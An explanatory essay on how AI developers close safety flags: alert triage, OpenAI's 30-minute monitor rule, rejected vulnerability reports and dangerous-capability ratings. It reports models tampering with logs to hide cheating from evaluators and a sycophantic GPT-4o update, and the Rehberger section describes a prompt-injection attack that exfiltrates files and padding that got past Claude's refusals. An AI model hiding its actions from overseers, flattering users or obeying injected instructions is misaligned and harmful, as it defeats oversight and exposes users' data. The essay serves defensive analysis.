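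Showing that a failure is rare enough to close a flag can take a lot of testing. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure. Using an AI model to label most of the failures cut the number of verified labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. They also prove that any valid method may need an arbitrarily long time if the true rate is only just below the tolerated rate. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance what to do if the testing budget runs out before there is enough evidence.

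### When nobody knows p or L

A developer facing a new kind of hazard has no record from which to estimate p, and can only guess at L. Medicine has the same difficulty after half a century of work on thresholds. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no consensus on the best way to set one. A supposedly neutral starting assumption doesn't solve the problem either. Winkler and colleagues found that different "uninformative" assumptions gave upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8 percent for the 167 patients.

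But the analyst doesn't need exact values if all the plausible ones fall on the same side of the threshold. After two clean checks the odds are 1 to 81, so closing is right if L is less than 81 times C. She can ask whether a false clearance would be at least 81 times as bad as a needless hold, which is easier than putting a number on either. People routinely make such judgements. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

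A sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see whether the decision changes, shows how much depends on each guess:

| Assumption | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3 |
| L is 20 times C | 1 |
| One flag in four is real | 4 |
| The check misses half of real hazards | 5 |
| L is 1,000 times C | 5 |
| The last three together | 10 |

If every plausible row gives the same answer, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If the answers differ, the analyst knows which guess to investigate. Measuring the check's miss rate on planted hazards may be more useful than running the check again.

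Where the range remains wide, a developer can adopt a precautionary default, such as treating every unfamiliar hazard as though L were 1,000 times C until someone shows otherwise. The default should apply to the decision rather than to the estimates behind it, because pessimistic estimates can make a hazard look less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. A "cautious" upper bound on the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 percent, while their best estimate put it at 5.3 percent. Similarly, a developer who assumes a high false-alarm rate for a monitor as a precaution will find its flags easier to dismiss.

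The objection is partly right for the worst hazards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if an undetectably rare event could cause unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected loss. If L were a million times C, the example flag would need eleven clean checks, and probably no developer has eleven independent ways to check the same thing. In that case it is better to reduce L, for instance by removing the access that would make a failure disastrous.

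### Holds that delay safety work

Another objection is that C is larger than it looks, because a hold also delays safety work. If counting those delays doubles C, the threshold in the example rises to about 2 percent and two clean checks are enough. Counting the delays can therefore change the decision, so a developer should include them when estimating C.

C should include only delays that the hold causes, though, and a false clearance also delays safety work because people have to drop what they're doing to deal with the resulting incident. C also depends on how much the developer stops. Cutting one agent's network access disrupts less than halting a whole training run, and a less disruptive hold justifies waiting for more evidence.

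The estimates also depend on who makes them, because much of L may fall on people outside the company. If a developer counts only a tenth of L in the worked example, its threshold rises to 9 percent, and it will close the flag after one clean check.

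## Triage: deciding that an alert is false or harmless

Few alerts get three independent checks, and most get only a few minutes of somebody's attention. That first look decides whether anyone examines the alert further. Mistakes at this stage are hard to discover because people rarely collect more evidence about an alert after dismissing it.

Two of the best-documented examples involve alerts about people rather than AI agents, but reviewers go through much the same steps as they would for a misbehaving agent. In Baltimore County, Maryland, software scans school camera footage for guns. At OpenAI, software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may become violent.

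### From signal to decision

Triage is limited by the data the monitor receives. The gun detector analyzes camera images, so it cannot find a weapon in a bag. OpenAI's monitors for agents analyze an agent's written reasoning and actions. The monitor scores each thing it detects. Anything that scores above a set threshold becomes an alert, and no person reviews the rest.

Many systems then filter the alerts again before they reach the person who decides. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), staff at Omnilert, which makes the gun detector, review its alerts and pass some to the school district. The district's safety staff either cancel the alert or notify the police.

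Reviewers can easily misread an alert's confidence score. Four students suing Omnilert over a false alert in 2025 claim that its software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. That score can be read as a probability only if about nine in ten alerts with the same score involve a gun. Otherwise, it may still be useful for ranking alerts, but a reviewer should not treat it as the chance that the alert is real.

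The reviewer can dismiss the alert, keep watching the agent, escalate the alert to someone with more knowledge or authority, or stop the activity. Watching makes sense when more evidence is likely to arrive before any harm does. It is a poor choice when the agent can do damage faster than a person can read its logs. Escalating has a similar weakness, since the agent keeps working until someone responds.

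### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, with a monitor that flags 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real then depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous runs are.

| Dangerous runs | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
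| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The monitor performs equally well in every row. In the last row, spending five minutes on each alert would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people, to find nine real cases. A team of four would have less than two minutes per alert.

The developer could raise the threshold. Suppose the stricter setting flags 0.1 percent of harmless runs but catches only 70 percent of dangerous ones. In the last row, reviewers would get about 107 alerts a day, seven of them real, but the monitor would miss three dangerous runs a day instead of one.

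Omnilert keeps its threshold low enough to send people anything that could be a firearm, because it considers missing a real gun the worst outcome. A student injured in a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing the company, alleging that its software was running and did not detect the gun. No court has ruled on the claim.

The figures from Baltimore County resemble the last row of the table. According to Matthews, Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the system and found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the school system over two years required a call to the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the school system, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

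Some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not wrong 99 percent of the time. Still, reviewers who handle such alerts every day learn that they will cancel almost all of them.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after many false ones. Even diligent reviewers can develop it, because they learn from results and dismissing an alert usually turns out fine. They also learn shortcuts, such as "this tool always goes off during backups", which fail when an agent does something dangerous during a backup. Reviewers may not learn from a wrong dismissal if nobody traces the later harm back to the alert.

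Alert fatigue depends on a person's role. In *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each of the 165 schools averages one about every two weeks, while the central safety office sees all 12. A principal may therefore take an alert much more seriously than the central staff do.

The Baltimore figures don't show whether the central staff became careless. The staff correctly cancelled the 2025 alert within two minutes, but a reviewer who cancelled every alert would have done the same. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a developer or a school system would have to slip known real cases into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

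### Language models as reviewers

A developer with 1,000 alerts a day may want a language model to read them first. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of a related task, classifying written reports of AI incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents in five ways, including by severity, cause and risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared eight models' answers with the agreed ones.

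The two experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models matched or beat the experts' severity score, but that score was low. Severity often determines how quickly anyone responds to an alert, so disagreement on it is a problem for human triage as well.

On the EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The researchers then had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classifications. But the researchers developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents they used for the test, so the result probably overstates the model's performance. With only ten incidents, one changed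 answer can also move a score by ten percentage points.

The models also differed in consistency. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 percent of the time on average, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, did so 69 percent of the time. With a model that inconsistent, someone who dislikes a "high" rating has a fair chance of getting a lower one by asking again.

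The study did not test the hardest part of triage, which is spotting a real alert among hundreds of false ones. Someone had already recognised all ten cases as incidents, so the results cannot show how often a model would dismiss a real alert.

A model that triages alerts about agents also has to read text that those agents produced. In its review of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. An automated reviewer therefore needs logs that the agent cannot edit, and it should not treat the agent's explanation as evidence that an alert is false.

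### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a 30-minute rule that applies only to the most severe alerts from the monitors that read its agents' reasoning, such as an alert that an agent has violated a critical security boundary. Such alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning behaviour, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

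Under the new rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the hacking test continue on June 27, when they saw no need to stop it.

The rule also allows only one reason for continuing a run, so responders cannot keep it going by accepting the risk or deciding that the problem belongs to another team. The rule might not have covered the June 27 alert, though, because that alert came from a network monitoring tool, and OpenAI describes the rule only as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning. The company is still developing escalation triggers that would also cover security signals.

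One short pause delays work only a little, but the delays add up. Suppose a developer gets 40 severe alerts a month, two of them real, and responders can prove 28 of the 38 false ones false in time. The other ten lead to needless pauses. If each pause takes six hours to resolve, the developer loses 60 hours of work a month in order to stop two real problems. These alerts also wake people at night, who may start to assume that the next one is false too.

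Hasty verdicts could defeat the rule. A responder with three minutes left can pause an experiment that colleagues have been waiting for, or write "false positive" and go back to sleep. They will have to explain the pause in the morning, but probably not the verdict. They may even write "false positive" sincerely, because it is easy to stretch the term to cover behaviour that really happened but seemed normal for the test.

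To prevent this, the developer could require the responder to say what actually happened and attach the record that shows it. The developer could also note how long each verdict took. If many "false positive" verdicts arrive in the 29th minute, responders are probably giving them to meet the deadline. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test whether its controls work, and staged violations could similarly test the responders.

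Someone could also avoid the rule by giving the alert a lower severity rating, since the 30-minute limit applies only to the most severe alerts. And the rule depends on paged staff responding. OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when they don't, but until that is ready, a run may continue because nobody answered the page.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

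In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that some believed the posts pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

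Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to police. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town in a letter (Fortune, 2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had found a violation of the usage policy, which was enough for a ban. But they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which the company's rule required for a referral to the police.

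So OpenAI did not dismiss the flag as false. It banned the user's account, but this did nothing about the possible danger to other people, and OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote there. She also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

Privacy is a serious argument for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and very few are planning an attack. Suppose that 100 people out of 100 million are, and that a review process catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in every 10,000 of the others. The police would get 90 real reports and about 10,000 false ones. Many of the false reports would be about people writing fiction, making dark jokes or describing thoughts they would never act on. The police might send armed officers to some of their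 homes. Other people in distress might stop confiding in anyone, and the police might start ignoring the reports.

OpenAI likewise said that alerting the authorities more broadly could cause unintended harm. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, called for greater openness from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. Openness would help because nobody can judge whether the threshold for referral is too high without knowing how many accounts a company flags and how many it refers.

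The privacy argument is strongest against referring every flagged account, and weaker against referring a case that an automated filter flagged and several human reviewers believed was a real danger. Such a case is much more likely to be genuine than the average flag, although outsiders cannot tell how much more likely. The word "imminent" was also a problem, because it excludes people who may be dangerous but are not about to act.

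OpenAI has since loosened its referral rule. O'Leary writes that the rule now covers users who pose a risk but don't discuss the target, means or timing of an attack in their conversations. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new rule, OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

News reports give too little detail about the messages to show whether the original decision was wrong on the evidence at the time, or whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. But since several reviewers thought the threat was real, OpenAI had good reason to ask for an expert opinion before closing the matter.

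It is also unclear when the rule changed. O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but did not get an answer. If the looser rule was already in force before the shooting, OpenAI had not re-examined a closed case that met it.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. He later said the company would do so, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). The request was reasonable, at least for borderline cases. When a company lowers its threshold, its reasons for closing some earlier flags no longer hold. Rereading those messages intrudes on users'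 privacy, but the company could limit this by recording how close each case came to the threshold and starting with the closest.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, armed police responded to a false alert that reviewers had already cancelled. On the evening of October 20, 2025, the school's gun detector flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of chips while he waited with friends after football practice.

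Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the students.

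According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the Inspector General's report found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

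The students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation. School officials say that she didn't know about it, and the Inspector General's account supports them. The students' lawsuit also alleges that she sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the footage. If she did, this made the problem worse, because a screenshot still shows a possible gun after someone has cancelled the alert.

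Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Principals get these notifications only for awareness, and the central safety staff decide whether to involve the police. But anyone with a picture of a possible gun can call the police, even though the procedure leaves that decision to the safety staff. The Inspector General also found that the school system loses control over the notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

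The same gap could let a dangerous AI system be released if an analyst reopens a flag but the release manager still has last week's message that it was closed. A decision about a flag therefore has to reach everyone who received the original alert, and anyone acting on the flag needs to see its current status first.

Reviewers can be wrong, so someone with new evidence should be able to reopen a canceled alert. Omnilert went too far when it said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The principal needed to know that three people had already looked at the image and found no threat. She could then have asked them about anything she thought they had missed.

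The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. The grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the finding doesn't address because it concerns only the software.

The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The app is the most direct remedy, since everyone would see an alert in the same format. Training is harder to rely on. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but no attendance logs confirmed this. None of these measures would make police check an alert's current status before sending armed officers. At Kenwood, the safety office had cancelled the alert eleven minutes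 before the principal reported it, so a call from the precinct to that office could have prevented the encounter.

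## Reports from staff and outside researchers that are rejected or closed

The safety staff in Baltimore County looked at the picture before they cancelled the alert, but a company can close a person's report of a flaw in an AI system without finding out whether it is true. This can happen because the first reader may check only whether the report meets the rules of the programme it came through.

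### How a report enters a company and how it ends

Outside researchers usually report flaws through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of security problems and often runs on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Other companies offer an email address or a web form. Employees can file a ticket, write to a manager or use an internal channel for safety concerns. Someone then checks each report against the company's policy, tries to reproduce the flaw, looks for earlier reports of it, and forwards the reports that pass these checks to the engineers.

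In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. The table shows the main reasons companies gave for refusing reports of certain AI flaws, and what each reason leaves unanswered.

| Reason for refusing | Companies | Still unknown |
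|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | Whether a more determined attacker could cause harm |
| Expected model behaviour | 7 | Whether the expected behaviour is dangerous |
| Not reproducible | 5 | How often the flaw occurs |
| Low risk | 4 | Who accepted the risk, and for what setting |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | How to protect users in the meantime |

A company can give any of these reasons without having found that its system is safe. When it closes a report as "expected behaviour", it concedes that the report is accurate.

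Companies have to limit which reports they pay for, since chatbots make too many false statements to pay a bounty for each one. But a decision not to pay becomes harmful when it also ends work on the problem. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues studied, yet only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports about them. The researchers suggest that companies at least track these reports, even if they don't pay for them.

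Written policies don't always reflect what companies do. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had still patched one that let attackers run code through its agent.

Closing a report as a duplicate is easier to defend, if the earlier report covers the same flaw and someone is dealing with it. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) describes a hole in the network sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that an attacker could use to extract passwords and source code. Anthropic released a fix on March 31, 2026. Three days later, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported the hole, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of its own finding.

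Guan accepts that timeline but objects that Anthropic issued no public advisory, so people who had relied on the sandbox for months did not know their passwords might have leaked. Anthropic answered that anyone could view the change in its public code. But few users read code changes, and updating the software does not secure a password that someone has already stolen.

### Why AI flaws are hard to classify

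Ordinary software usually fails the same way each time, so a triager can repeat the reporter's steps and see the result. But a language model may follow a malicious instruction only one time in five. A triager who tries that attack three times will see it fail every time in about half of cases, and may honestly write "cannot reproduce".

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that do not count as security flaws. One category covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. OpenAI accepts such a report only if the attack works at least half the time. The rule saves staff from investigating an attack that worked only once by chance, but an attack that works one time in ten would still succeed against about 100 of every 1,000 people targeted. OpenAI could reasonably pay less for reports of less reliable attacks and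 still investigate them.

Under the new programme, OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports and can reroute them to each other, which should make it harder for either team to close a report as the other's problem. Most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) remain outside the public programme, although OpenAI runs private bounties for some. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers rewards case by case and looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which favours flaws that engineers already know how to fix.

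### Johann Rehberger's report to Anthropic

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to steal files through Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He described the method and Anthropic's response in *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

Claude could run code in a sandbox that was allowed to contact only a short list of websites, including Anthropic's own service for uploading files. An attacker could hide instructions in a document and wait for someone to ask Claude to summarise it. Claude would then copy the person's private data into a file and use the attacker's key to upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules did not block the upload because it went to an approved address.

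The attack worked on Rehberger's first try. Then Claude refused his instructions for a long time, until he padded them with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." His proposed fix supports his view, because engineers could have limited the sandbox to contacting the logged-in user's account without retraining the model.

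On October 30, after he had published the attack, Rehberger added that Anthropic now agreed the report was in scope and that closing it had been a mistake. Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup". According to Techzine, the company also said it had already documented the risk publicly. In its instructions, Anthropic warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending out data, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

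Anthropic had corrected its reason for closing the report, but its new position was close to accepting the risk. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor wrote in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it. PromptArmor used the same upload route to steal a loan document from Cowork, an Anthropic agent for everyday office work released two days earlier. Cowork gave Claude access to folders on people's computers and was meant for people with no technical training, so Anthropic needed to reconsider the old decision before launching it.

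Rehberger later reported a different attack, which made Claude Code run an attacker's program. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In Auto Mode, the agent acts without asking permission at each step. By Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic called this mode a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee".

Rehberger argues that users should isolate such agents and not trust the model to protect them, so he and Anthropic largely agree about the technology. But Auto Mode had recently become the default setting. Anthropic's reply is reasonable for a user who knows the risk and has isolated the agent, but much weaker for someone who never chose the setting.

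### Outside reports to OpenAI

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that outside researchers felt OpenAI had initially disregarded their findings. One case involved the security company Hacktron in July 2026. Its researchers said that OpenAI at first "took issue with their approach". That was a dispute over methods, and Hacktron's own timeline does not show OpenAI rejecting the report.

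In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the researchers rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob describe how they took over OpenAI's community forum by exploiting a flaw in the software that processed uploaded images. A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, then let them into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there they could reach the company's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they proposed a harmless change to that code.

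The researchers reported the forum flaw on the morning of July 25 and added the proof that afternoon. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. But Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and on September 1 OpenAI paid them $6,500. The company said that its bounty excluded testing on the forum and that the payment covered only the flaw on its own side.

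OpenAI had a fair point about the forum, because another company, Discourse, hosts it, and OpenAI cannot give strangers permission to break into Discourse's servers. But a triager who applied the exclusion strictly might have closed a report showing that outsiders could reach OpenAI's internal code. Companies should judge the danger separately from the reporter's conduct. OpenAI did so by fixing the flaw the same day, although its reaction could discourage others from reporting flaws.

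A less prominent report was handled less well. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, found a bug that exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation told Frenkel and colleagues that the report stalled in OpenAI's bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the bug and paid $500.

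Hacktron's researchers had also messaged friends at OpenAI, and Rehberger had a blog that journalists read, so each could get attention outside the official channel. A researcher with neither might have given up, and the company would have counted the report as closed.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company takes reports seriously and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. His statement fits the speed of the Hacktron fix but is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account.

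### Warnings from staff

Employees can take warnings directly to the people in charge, who may still give more weight to evidence that looks firmer. In April 2025, before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it.

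The update was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The company called the decision to launch "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The testers had not identified sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, so OpenAI had to weigh a vague warning against favourable numbers. The company also had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

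But the favourable user trial was poor evidence against the warning, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose 80 percent of sycophantic updates would do well in such a trial, compared with 60 percent of other updates. A good result would then raise the odds of sycophancy by a third, yet OpenAI treated the good result as a reason to worry less. The training had a similar weakness, since it rewarded the model partly for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up.

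OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and had other people compare the new model's answers with the old model's. This might have turned a vague impression into a testable claim. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good.

Frenkel and colleagues report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

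The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that nothing changed rests on employees who spoke anonymously. The article doesn't specify which tests they meant, so it is unclear whether acting on the emails would have prevented the breach, though the hacking tests did run without OpenAI's reasoning monitors.

As reported, the executives' answer addressed only the downsides of waiting, not how likely the problem was or how much damage it could do. A general warning such as "we are not monitoring enough" is also easier to dismiss than an alert about a particular run, because there may be no ticket to close and no test that would settle it. Asking the employees which runs lacked monitoring would have produced a list that someone could check.

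OpenAI doesn't always overrule such concerns. In September 2026, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. By then the company had been through the breach and months of public criticism, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would have handled the same warning in the spring.

### Appeals, written reasons and updates

A formal appeal would give every reporter the second review that Wardle got through his friends. For a report like Rehberger's, the second reader should come from the other team, because the mistake was about which team was responsible for the problem. Another security triager working from the same policy might well have agreed with the first.

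Appeals could take a lot of time, because bounties attract more reports and language models make it easy to write a convincing account of a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose a developer closes 950 reports a month and reporters appeal a tenth of those decisions. If each appeal takes an hour to review, the total is 95 hours. If four of the closures were wrong, that is about 24 hours for each correction, which is justified for a flaw that exposes private files but not for a trivial bug. The developer could limit appeals to reports that claim serious harm. It should also reread a random sample of closed reports that nobody appealed, since some reporters with a good case will not bother to appeal.

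Written reasons make a bad closure easier to challenge. Rehberger could dispute Anthropic's decision because the company had told him it considered the flaw a model safety issue. A useful closing note would include whether the reported behaviour occurred, which team is now responsible for it, and whether the company has fixed the problem or accepted the risk, none of which can be learned from the label "out of scope".

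Regular updates would help most with reports that sit unread, as Wardle's did. Piao and colleagues found that 65 percent of the policies that mention AI flaws commit to a timeline for responding. But a company can meet a response deadline by repeating that a report is "under review", so the report should also go to someone more senior if the company misses the date for a decision.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must give anyone who reports through it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

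The channel covers violations of the law and specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A warning about limited monitoring might not qualify. The law also doesn't require a second reviewer or give outside researchers a right to updates.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes to help outside researchers, namely standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for those acting in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. A standard report that recorded the number of attempts and successes would make it harder to misuse "cannot reproduce" as a reason to close it. A shared system would help with flaws like the one in the forum's image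 software, which Hacktron had to report to OpenAI and Discourse separately. Legal protection is harder to design, because a promise from OpenAI not to sue would not stop Discourse from suing.

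## Ruling out or lowering a dangerous-capability rating

An outside researcher can prove that a security hole exists by using it, but nobody can safely prove in the same way that an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers instead give models safer tests, such as questions about failed laboratory experiments, and use the scores to rate how dangerous the models' abilities are. A high rating works much like an open flag because it obliges the developer to add safeguards until the developer lowers the rating or decides that it was never warranted.

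### From threshold to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, it describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

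A model is rated High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is someone with basic technical training in a relevant field, and the help must go beyond what 2021 tools could provide. A model is rated Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat from start to finish with connected equipment and no human involvement.

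Testing for these abilities directly would be dangerous, so OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills and sets a warning score for each beforehand. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with that model, describes one such test. Scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used and planted errors for the model to find. OpenAI set the warning score at 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs.

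The results go to a panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. The company's leadership then makes the final decision. A High rating requires strong safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

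Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level, so that the company has time to prepare a response. An alert does not establish that the model is dangerous, and DeepMind can still conclude after a closer look that it is below that level. But if many models in a row set off the alert and are then judged to be below the dangerous level, somebody should check whether the closer look could still recognise a dangerous one.

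### Below the threshold, or not shown to be above it

If a model scores below the warning level on every test, OpenAI's panel may conclude that it does not have High capability. But OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, so the model may be more capable than its scores show.

To show that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold, a developer needs a test that any model above the threshold would almost certainly pass, and evidence that the model failed it even with the tools, training and time that a determined attacker could give it. If either is missing, the developer has only failed to show that the model is above the threshold.

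A precautionary rating deals with this uncertainty by treating the model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. In June 2025, OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach the High level (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). A month later, the company gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on its own. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company could not be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

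OpenAI rated GPT-5 the same way in August 2025. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High, but considered the model "on the cusp". In a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, GPT-5 scored 41.4 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for human experts. But when OpenAI asked models to correct errors in published laboratory protocols, none reached the median expert's 42 percent.

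In the earlier worked example, closing a flag was reasonable only when the chance of a real hazard was below about 1 percent. The chance is far higher for a model close to the threshold, so the precaution makes sense.

OpenAI did not apply the same caution in cybersecurity, where it concluded that GPT-5 was not High. The main model solved none of five simulated attacks without hints. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Four failures are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that could solve half of all hard challenges might still fail four chosen at random. The model also had only 50 turns per challenge. Together with the simulated attacks, the results still suggest that GPT-5 was further from the threshold in cybersecurity than in biology, so the different treatment was defensible.

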